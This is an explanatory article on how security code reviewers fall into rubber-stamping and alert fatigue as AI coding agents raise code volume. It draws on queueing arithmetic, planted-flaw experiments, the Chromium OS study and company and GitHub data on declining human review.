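# Rubber-stamping and alert fatigue: how security reviewers fail when there is too much code to review

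## What happens when more code arrives than security reviewers can read?

Code review means reading a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the product. Companies and open-source projects use it to catch mistakes, spread knowledge of the code among colleagues and keep some control over what they ship. Some mistakes are security flaws, which let an outsider read other people's data, take over their accounts or run commands on their machines. A security reviewer is anyone whose approval or judgment should stop such flaws, whether a specialist or a developer reading a colleague's work.

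When more changes and warnings arrive than reviewers have time to examine, two failures tend to follow. Rubber-stamping is approving a change or an action without the examination that approval should certify. Alert fatigue is when people pay less attention to warnings, and respond to them less, because there are so many and so few of them matter. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run tests by themselves, have made both problems more pressing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, call review the control point that determines what a coding agent does to a team's software. They based this theory on a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, so it rests more on what practitioners argue in public than on measured practice.

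### From pull request to release

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop adds a page where customers can download their old invoices. She, or an agent working on her instructions, submits the code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before anyone merges them into the shared codebase.

Automated tools check a change before a reviewer reads it. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes how a submission to GitHub, a platform where many teams keep their code, can trigger automated tests, checks on existing features and scans for vulnerabilities. Static analysis inspects the source code for likely flaws without running it. In this change, it might flag the line that builds a file name from text the customer typed, since an attacker could use that line to fetch other files. A dependency scanner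 compares the program's outside libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities, and would raise an alert if the developer had chosen an old version of a library for making PDFs. A secret scanner looks for passwords and access keys left in the code.

Each of these tools produces alerts, which are warnings that someone must judge. A person can also raise an alert by reporting a flaw. Triage means deciding whether an alert is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. A false positive is an alert about something that is not a real problem. The warning about the file name would be a false positive if another part of the program already rejected odd file names, but the person doing triage would have to find that part before dismissing the warning.

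Then, in peer review, a colleague reads the change and can comment, ask for corrections or approve it. The author may be a machine. *AIDev* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, describes a pull request written by the Copilot agent. A human reviewer commented on it, and the agent addressed the comment in a further commit (a saved set of edits). A substantive review is one with at least one comment from a human. A silent approval is an approval by a human who leaves no written comment. It does not prove carelessness, since the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to say.

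In the public GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, about 14% of merged pull requests written by people had no human review. For pull requests written by agents, the share was above 50% in mid-2025 and fell towards 14% by early 2026. In that sample, more AI-written code has therefore not meant that a growing share goes without human review, but these figures don't measure how careful the reviews were.

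A change to sensitive code may go on to a specialist security review. According to SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, a post by a consultancy that sells code audits, security issues concentrate where a program enforces policy: logins and permissions, quotas, approval workflows, and the movement of money. The invoice page is one such place. A specialist would ask what happens when customer 1001 requests customer 1002's invoice. If the code returns any invoice whose number it receives, every customer can read every other customer's invoices. The automated tests may still pass, because each test logs in as the invoice's owner. A scanner may also find nothing, because the flaw is a missing check.

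After approval, someone merges the change, and it goes out with the next release. A flaw that passes every check and reaches the released software is called an escaped vulnerability. Alerts keep coming after the release. Researchers may publish a flaw in the PDF library a year later, and the dependency scanner then raises an alert about code that nobody has touched since. Somebody has to triage that alert, but it is too late to block the pull request.

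### How much of the code AI writes

Most of what is known about how much code AI writes comes from companies that sell AI. Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of all new code at Google, up from 50% in the autumn of 2025, and that engineers approved it. The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. By September the share had passed 90% of "contributions", according to the company's stock-market listing filing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

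All of these figures are self-reported. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and that no outside party has verified the internal records behind the figure. The 80% figure is defined more clearly, as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The definition can change the figure considerably. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earlier claimed 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that a minority of teams had reached that level and that the company average was "more like 50%". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that there is no measurement for the software industry as a whole.

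Reviewers' workload depends on how much code there is, not on what share of it AI wrote. If AI wrote three quarters of the same amount of code, reviewers would have no more to read than before. But volume has grown, at very different rates in different places. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but a count of lines is a better measure of how much reviewers must read. On GitHub, merged pull requests rose about fourfold in a year, and agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*.

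The GitHub totals probably overstate the increase for established teams. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual report, attributes about 55% of all commits since June to newly created projects, many of which may have no reviewers. A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which used records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026, is closer to ordinary working conditions. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after companies in the study introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% on average and pull requests by 23%. These increases are much smaller than the fourfold one, but they can still be enough to cause problems.

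### A team with 80 hours

Review capacity is the number of changes or alerts that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Suppose two people each spend 40 hours a week reviewing, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. Their combined 80 hours give them a capacity of 160 changes a week. If 120 changes arrive, they are busy 75% of the time and have 20 hours to spare.

If arrivals grow 3.1 times, to 372 a week, reviewers with 4,800 minutes a week can read everything only by cutting each review to about 13 minutes. They would leave 212 changes a week unreviewed if they kept spending 30 minutes on each. One company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

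The team would notice trouble long before that point. Changes arrive unevenly, and some take much longer to read than others. Reviewers can't use a quiet Tuesday to review what a colleague will submit on Thursday, so a busy Thursday leaves a backlog. How long the backlog lasts depends on the team's spare capacity. When 120 changes arrive each week, the team can review 40 more, so it clears a backlog of 20 in half a week. When 152 arrive, it can review only 8 more, so the same backlog takes two and a half weeks to clear, and another burst may well arrive before then.

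The standard formula for the simplest kind of queue puts numbers on this. Treat the team as one queue, with changes arriving at random, reviews of varying length and the oldest change always next. The mean time in the system, from submission to the end of the review, is then

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates per week and the answer in weeks. At 120 changes a week this is 1/40 of a week, or one working hour. The rest follows in the same way:

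| Changes arriving per week | Share of time the team is busy | Mean time in the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 75% | 1 hour |
| 144 | 90% | 2.5 hours |
| 152 | 95% | 5 hours |
| 156 | 97.5% | 10 hours |
| 159 | 99.4% | 40 hours |

Between the first row and the third, arrivals grow by just over a quarter and the delay grows fivefold. Treating the two reviewers as one queue is a simplification, but it changes the results little. The formula for two separate reviewers gives about 1.1 hours at 120 changes and 5.1 hours at 152. At 160 changes or more, the delay no longer has a steady average. With 372 arrivals, the backlog grows by 212 every week, and after a month it amounts to more than five weeks of work.

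Chen and Stratton's results look roughly like those of a team moving along this curve. UA.News reports that with 23% more pull requests, the mean time from submission to merging rose by 49%. In the invented team, a 23% rise would have tripled the delay, to a little over 3 hours. At the real companies, however, the share of employees who took part in reviewing also rose by 14%. Part of the extra time went into going back and forth over the code rather than waiting in line, since the share of requests in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled and comments per request rose by 35%.

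That last result shows a weakness in the invented example, which assumes that review time stays at 30 minutes. AI-written code can take longer to review. SRLabs observes that it often lacks an explanation of intent that a human vouches for, so reviewers have to work out what a change should do before they can judge whether it is safe. If that raised the time for a proper review from 30 minutes to 40, capacity would drop from 160 changes to 120, and a team that had been comfortable at 120 would be at capacity with no increase in pull requests.

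### What gives way

The whole problem fits in one line. Let n be the number of changes that arrive in a week, s the share of them that reviewers examine, t the hours they spend on each and H the hours they have. Then

s × n × t ≤ H

If a team spends half an hour reviewing every change, 120 changes take 60 hours, which fits into the 80 available, but 372 changes take 186 hours. A team can respond to overload only by spending less time on each change, leaving some unreviewed, reducing the number that arrive, adding review capacity, or combining these.

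Teams usually reduce incoming work by refusing some of it. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* describes a setting that lets project maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from certain users. SRLabs recommends a similar limit on how many findings a scanner may raise on one pull request. It also recounts how curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 to reduce the number of poor ones. A cap does not by itself distinguish worthless items from valuable ones, so its safety depends on what it keeps out.

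Adding capacity is slower. If the invented team hired a third full-time reviewer, it could handle 240 changes a week, which is still 132 too few. Software can do some of the reading. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change before it merges. After looking back at past incidents on its claude.ai service, the company estimates that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. It still calls human code review "a new bottleneck", citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

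Both of these responses need a decision, and often a budget, from someone above the reviewer. A reviewer can spend less time on each item or leave some unexamined without asking anyone, so an overloaded team is likely to drift towards doing that first. Which failure results depends largely on what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

When a pull request cannot merge without approval, a reviewer who does nothing immediately holds up the author, and perhaps a release, and the author knows who is responsible. Rejecting the change takes effort, because the reviewer has to read the code to find reasons and then explain them. Approving it takes one click and ends the wait, so reviewers are under pressure to approve. The invented team could give 160 changes their full half hour, approve the other 212 in a few seconds each, and finish the week with an empty queue and 372 approvals on record. SRLabs,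 a consultancy, makes a similar prediction based on judgment rather than measurement: when generation outpaces verification, teams "optimize for closing items, not for reducing risk".

Merge rates cannot show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping code. According to @IT, the share of GitHub pull requests with agent involvement that merged within two weeks rose from 83% in February 2026 to 90% in September, while the rate for other pull requests stayed at about 86%. Either better code from the agents or less demanding reviewers could explain the rise.

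When an alert doesn't block anything, the pressure is to ignore it. Nobody is waiting for an answer, the software keeps running, and opening the alert takes time that the reviewer could spend on a pull request whose author is asking about it. Suppose the two reviewers also receive 300 alerts a week, and each takes 10 minutes to triage properly. Triage would then take 50 of their 80 hours and leave time for only 60 of the 120 changes that used to fit easily, so they have to drop some of the work, and the alerts are easier to drop.

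Alert fatigue comes partly from lack of time and partly from experience. When only a small share of the items examined are really dangerous (a low base rate), even a decent scanner can produce mostly false positives, and people who have opened many of them come to expect the next one to be false too. As SRLabs puts it, "Unbounded output trains teams to ignore tools." Hiring another reviewer would relieve the shortage of time within weeks, but the expectation may last longer, because people who no longer open the alerts won't see that they have improved.

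Both failures can happen with either code changes or alerts. Some teams set a scanner to block a merge until a person has dealt with its alerts. Dismissing an alert then works as an approval, so a reviewer who dismisses it unread to let a colleague proceed is rubber-stamping. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project doesn't have to answer a stranger's pull request, and may ignore it for months just as an office worker ignores a scanner's warning.

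## How many vulnerabilities do reviewers find when they have time?

Overload does harm when reviewers miss flaws they would have caught with more time, so the amount of harm depends on what share of flaws they catch in good conditions. That share can't be calculated from records of real reviews, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. Researchers instead plant flaws in a change, give it to developers who have nothing else to review, and count how many developers notice the flaws.

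### A short change with a planted flaw

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed one change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers asked for an ordinary review and did not mention security.

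Eighty reviewers got a version open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The program pasted an employee number straight into a database query, so anything typed there could become part of the query. The other 66 reviewers got a version that accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from using unchecked input, and their fixes are much the same. Yet 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity. SQL injection is a textbook attack, and many of those who caught it said it was common and easy to notice, whereas reviewers had to think up the negative-number attack themselves.

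The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to read the code again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity, 7 did. The other 60 people, 41% of the total, never found the flaw, even though they knew it was somewhere in about 140 lines.

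The reviewers who missed the vulnerability were probably looking for something else. Most of those who found the SQL injection only on the second reading said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One of them wrote, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices". Carelessness is a weaker explanation, because the researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which 76 people found, and they saw no clear link between finding the bug and finding the vulnerability.

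Reviewers who know from the start that they are looking for security flaws also miss some. In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. The more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and people who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Braz and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that manual review is not very effective.

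### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how much difference the instruction makes, using 150 people and a 160-line change that lets users register for a web service. The change had two planted flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who checked the material beforehand spotted both flaws, so it is possible to find them by reading.

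The researchers assigned people at random to four groups:

| What reviewers received | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The instruction and a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

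Of the reviewers who received the instruction, 84 of 117 (72%) found at least one vulnerability, three times the share among those who didn't receive it (8 of 33, or 24%). Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. The odds, meaning the number who found something divided by the number who didn't, rose about eightfold, from 0.32 to 2.55.

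Tripling detection with a short instruction is still a large effect. But of the 117 people given the instruction, only 43 found both flaws, and 33 found neither.

The checklists made no significant difference, although the short one contained only items that applied to the change. Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 said it helped, and a few said they had ignored it or read it only after the review. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

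These detection rates could be too low, since developers may read more attentively when the code belongs to their own project and mistakes have consequences. They could also be too high, because only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment finished it, and those who did were probably keener than the average reviewer.

A survey by Braz and Bacchelli (2022) suggests that many everyday peer reviews resemble the first row of the table more than the second. When asked what they focus on when they review code, only 9 developers mentioned security, but 111 said they always consider it once the survey brought it up. There were 182 respondents, according to The Daily Swig's *The road to DevSecOps isn't always the smoothest*, and 105 of them worked on security-sensitive software. Developers who didn't mention security at first may still consider it when they review code. Some developers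 also expect someone else to check for security problems. One person in the uninstructed group explained missing the MD5 flaw by writing, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

The 2022 experiment also suggests which flaws a hurried reviewer would miss first. People who took longer over the review were more likely to find the logged password, and people who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither factor had a significant effect on finding MD5. People's explanations fit this pattern. Among those who had only the instruction, the most common reason for missing the password was overlooking it, and the most common reason for missing MD5 was lack of knowledge. A reviewer who knows that MD5 is unsafe can recognise the name at a glance, but has to follow the data through the code to notice what ends up in a log file. Haste would probably hinder the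 second task more. However, the researchers did not set how long anyone spent, so the people who took longer may simply have been more careful.

### What got past reviewers at Chromium OS

Experiments with planted flaws use small, self-contained changes and volunteers who have never seen the code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) instead compares real reviews that caught a security flaw with real reviews that approved code containing one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system project that requires a review of every change.

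To find reviews that caught a flaw, the researchers searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing words such as "overflow" or "password", then read the promising ones. They confirmed 516 in which a reviewer had spotted a real flaw and the code's author had agreed. To find the misses, they started from 239 security flaws that the project had later fixed and traced the faulty lines back to the changes that had introduced them. This gave 374 reviews that had let a flaw through. Because the researchers collected the two groups separately, comparing them can show how catches and misses differ, but not what share of flaws reviewers caught.

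The kind of flaw made a great difference:

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer size | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
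| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function from a single line. To find an access control flaw, like the invoice page that showed customers each other's invoices, a reviewer has to know what the rest of the system allows and notice that a check is missing. The result for input checks also fits the 2021 experiment, in which most people missed the unchecked quantity.

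Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers built the two groups. Comments about dangerous functions are easy to find with a keyword search, while a minor flaw of that sort might never appear in the list of security bugs if reviewers missed it. The missed flaws also include only those that someone later discovered. But the differences are so large that these selection effects are unlikely to explain all of them.

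The researchers then fitted a statistical model to find which features of a review separated catches from misses. The strongest predictor was the number of directories (folders of code) that the change touched. Each additional directory was associated with about a quarter lower odds of catching the flaw. The number of directories correlated so closely with the number of files and the number of changed lines that the researchers kept only one of the three in the model, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers struggle more with long changes or with changes spread across many directories.

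Reviewers were more likely to find vulnerabilities in files they had often reviewed before. The odds of finding one were also 4.55 times as high in changes labelled as bug fixes, perhaps because people expect problems in code that has already failed.

Reviewers with more past reviews on the project were less likely to catch a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or rushed, or that finding security flaws takes a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The result is weak evidence about overload because the count covers a reviewer's whole history on the project and doesn't show how busy they were in the week of the miss. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the planted flaw.

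Reviews that caught a flaw tended to last longer, but this result needs similar caution. The researchers measured the time from the start of the review until someone merged or abandoned the change, which includes waiting and the time the author takes to repair a flaw. Finding a flaw can therefore make a review longer. Files with more comments had slightly lower odds of a catch, even though comments might seem a sign of care.

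Adding reviewers may help little, because their misses are probably not independent. Reviewers with similar training are likely to overlook the same things, and each may assume that another has checked the security. If misses were independent and each reviewer had a 21% chance of noticing the unchecked quantity, three reviewers would catch it 1 − 0.79³ = 51% of the time. At Chromium OS, however, the number of reviewers made no detectable difference to whether they caught a vulnerability, once the model took other features into account.

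### Where the 400-line rule comes from

A common rule in code review is to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The rule comes from a study at Cisco that finished in May 2006. According to CMCrossroads' *code review*, 50 developers working on Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software reviewed every change for ten months, and the study drew on 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. That averages 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the study's recommended maximum.

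Smart Bear, which sold code review software, analysed the data and published the results. Conley points out in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the Cisco developers used Smart Bear's own tool, Code Collaborator. The company had a commercial interest in the findings, though that doesn't make them wrong.

CMCrossroads reports that the tool recorded the number of lines, the hours people spent and the number of defects they found. Smart Bear's main result concerned defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which reproduces Smart Bear's summary, reports that density "decreased dramatically" once a review went above 200 lines. The summary leaves out the statistical methods and refers readers to a book chapter for them.

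The density of defects found can drop even when reviewers catch the same share of them. Suppose they find three of the four defects in a 100-line change and six of the eight in a 600-line change. They catch three quarters both times, but the density drops from 30 per 1,000 lines to 10. Large changes may well have fewer defects per line, for example because they include copied or generated files.

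According to a popular version of the rule, reviewers will find 70 to 90% of defects if they also spread the reading over no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Calculating that share requires knowing or estimating how many defects the code contained, and a record of the defects reviewers found isn't enough to determine that number. The number is known in the planted-flaw experiments, where the changes ran from 137 to 160 lines, well within the limit. Reviewers still fell short of the 70 to 90% range. Only 52% of the people in the 2021 experiment found even the ordinary bug.

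The Chromium OS study gives a better reason to prefer small changes, because it concerns security flaws and includes some that reviewers are known to have missed. It doesn't support a specific limit of 200 or 400 lines. Braz and colleagues also warn that their results might not hold for large changes, or for changes that address several issues at once, because these take more mental effort to review. Small changes probably help reviewers find flaws, but a team that keeps every change under 400 lines should still expect to miss many.

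### When an AI wrote the code

The experiments from 2021 and 2022 used code written by people. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) is a small study of how developers check code from an AI assistant, based on 14 coding sessions. In just two of them, the participant uncovered a security problem that the task had not mentioned.

One of these participants noticed that the assistant's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the submitted request instead of the login session, so anyone could have changed the request and edited another person's profile. The flaw is similar to the missing check on the invoice page, and the participant found it without being prompted. The other participant asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant mentioned denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic, and the participant admitted not having thought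 of them. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

The figure of two out of 14 can't be compared with the earlier detection rates, because the participants were building software with the assistant, not reviewing a colleague's finished change, and nobody had planted the same flaw for all of them to find. The sessions do suggest that the problem seen in the earlier experiments persists with AI-written code, and that few people look for security flaws unless something prompts them.

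The planted-flaw experiments also cannot show directly how detection changes as work piles up, because each participant read only one change. But the results do allow a rough estimate for the invented team of two from the previous section. If the team gives 160 of its 372 weekly changes a full review and approves the rest unread, it examines 43% of them. Suppose that flaws are spread evenly across the changes and that reviewers who are looking for security problems catch 61% of the flaws in the changes they read, the rate for MD5 in the group that had only the instruction. The team then catches 0.43 × 0.61, or about 26%, of all flaws. If its reviewers are not thinking about security and catch only 21% of the flaws in what they read, the team catches about 9% of all flaws.

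The team could instead spend 13 minutes reading each of the 372 changes. This could be better or worse, depending on how fast detection falls as reading time shrinks, but neither experiment varied the time people had.

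## Do people review less carefully as AI writes more code?

Company records and public code repositories reflect more ordinary working conditions than the experiments with planted flaws. They cover thousands of reviews by people who also had other work to do, both before and after coding agents became common. They show which changes a person reviewed, whether the reviewer wrote anything, and how long the review took, but not how many flaws reviewers missed.

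Reviewers might go easier on a change because an agent wrote it, or they might give every change less attention because there are so many. The most detailed study so far found that human review became thinner across the whole company as the number of changes grew, but it found no sign that reviewers went easier on AI-written changes.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers asking them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

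The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. As mentioned earlier, pull requests at this company grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

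Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, in which a person wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39% to about 21%. Silent approvals stayed around 50%.

These percentages hide how much the totals changed. The table starts from 100 pull requests before the growth and applies the later shares to the 310 that would arrive afterwards:

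| Human review | Before | After | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

The number of substantive reviews rose, even though their share nearly halved. Of the 210 extra pull requests, 26 received a substantive review, 96 received a silent approval and 88 received no human review.

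The calculation assumes that the shares start from the same months as the volume figure, which compares April 2026 with January to April 2025. He and colleagues don't give a starting month for the shares, but another of their results suggests that the match is close enough. Dividing the growth in the table by the 1.5-fold growth in reviewers gives about 1.1 times as many substantive reviews per reviewer and 1.9 times as many silent approvals. The company's records show a similar change for the median reviewer, who kept commenting in about three reviews a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

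The figure of 1.7 is still approximate. Among merged pull requests, the share of reviews that were substantive peaked at about 48% before the company set its target. Measured from that peak, the number of substantive reviews would have risen by a factor of only about 1.3.

Not all of the change came from reviewers being less careful. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began merging some changes with AI review and automatic approval, without a human reviewer. Skipping human review in these cases was a deliberate decision rather than rubber-stamping. The published figures don't show how many of the changes without human review were merged this way.

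At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merging, and that figure then fell. For pull requests with a substantive review, the same figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth. The company became faster by giving a smaller share of its changes a substantive review. In terms of the earlier inequality, s × n × t ≤ H, it handled a larger n mostly by letting s fall.

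### AI-written changes in the same month

He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Less careful review should have led to fewer comments and faster merges. AI-written changes were also no less likely to have a human reviewer. The number of revision rounds did not rise, so extra repair work by authors probably doesn't explain the longer time to merge.

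These results are compatible with the general decline, because a comparison within one month can't detect a loss of attention that affects all of that month's changes equally. Developers also chose which tasks to give to AI, and the AI-written changes may have been harder to understand in ways their length doesn't reflect.

The company's quality measures also looked steady. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. At the level of AI use that developers had reached by April 2026, each developer submitted about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. In the week or two after an AI-written change merged, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about the same amount. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

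Reverts are a weak sign of security, however, because people revert a change when they notice it has broken something. The flaw in the earlier invoice page breaks nothing, so nobody notices it until someone tries another customer's invoice number, perhaps months later. Even then, a developer would probably just add the missing check, which would count as a bug fix, not a revert.

Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work, to about 2.6 times their earlier number. Without access to the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

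He et al. found the decline in human review at one company with generous AI budgets and a public target. They had no similar company without such a target for comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed to the decline.

### What reviewers report about their own work

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large multinational software company whether they thought they were doing a worse job of reviewing, which a drop in comments can't show. They interviewed 24 people, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The survey ran in July and August 2026 and drew 2,590 usable responses, though not everyone saw every question.

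| What reviewers reported | At least half the time | More often than before AI-assisted coding | Less often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| A change merged without the review they wanted to give it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

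The difference between "more often" and "less often" in the last row could be due to chance. 56% of respondents said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Similar majorities said reviewing drained them more than before and that they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and another said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

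These answers are the most direct evidence that care has declined, because reviewers report falling short of their own standard. But the answers depend on memory, and at most about 300 people answered each question that compared the present with the past. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those who find reviewing a burden may have been more likely to do so.

However, 71% of those asked said their reviewing had shifted towards larger concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. A reviewer who leaves naming and layout to automated tools will write fewer comments without being any less careful about what matters most. The shift could even help reviewers catch flaws such as faulty access control, which reviewers at Chromium OS mostly missed. It would help less if authors can't explain their own changes.

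Reviewers also say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in those from people, and respondents were more likely to withhold approval from the AI-written ones if they were still unsure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also had 239 respondents, possibly from the same survey. They wanted AI-written code to have a clear purpose, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it, but did not reject it on principle. Both papers record what people say they do, and reviewers who hold AI-written code to a higher standard may still have too little time to apply it.

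### How many changes go unreviewed on GitHub

Studies of public GitHub projects seem to disagree widely about how often AI-written changes go unreviewed, mostly because they include different projects and count different things as a review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews in projects for which it had pull requests from both coding agents and people. In those projects, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of those written by people. Across all 33,596 agent pull requests it examined in fairly popular projects, 61% had no recorded review, but that figure includes projects for which it had no human pull requests to compare.

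The 61% therefore largely reflects which projects the agents worked in. Subtracting the shared projects leaves about 24,000 agent pull requests in other projects, and about 74% of those had no review. Many of these other projects may review little of anyone's code, but the data include no human-written pull requests from them to check this against.

A "review" in these figures could also come entirely from another AI agent. In the shared projects, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones, but the comments people wrote differed. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74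 per 100 human-written ones. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and the comparison doesn't account for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it silently. Their 30% is therefore closest to the substantive share at the company that doubled its output, which fell from 39% to 21%. It isn't comparable to that company's 68%, which includes silent approvals.

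*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Among merged pull requests that people submitted under their own names, 79% of those written with an AI agent had no review or comment from another person, compared with 20% of those written without an agent. But when an agent submitted the pull request from its own account, only 2% of merged changes lacked human feedback.

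Much of the gap between 79% and 2% may come from how the researchers counted feedback. Comments from the developer who assigned the task count as outside feedback if Copilot opens the pull request from its own account, but not if the developer opens it under her own name. Across both groups, 64% of pull requests got no outside human feedback, which is still far above the 20% for human-written changes.

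The type of work may explain some of the remaining gap. The AI-assisted changes that received the least attention came from contributors with no earlier code in the project. About 87% of these changes had no outside feedback, and they merged in a little over four hours on average, compared with almost four days for changes that such contributors wrote without AI. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI for the easiest tasks, but they did not check what the tasks were. Some of the new contributors may also have merged their own changes in small projects with nobody else available to review them.

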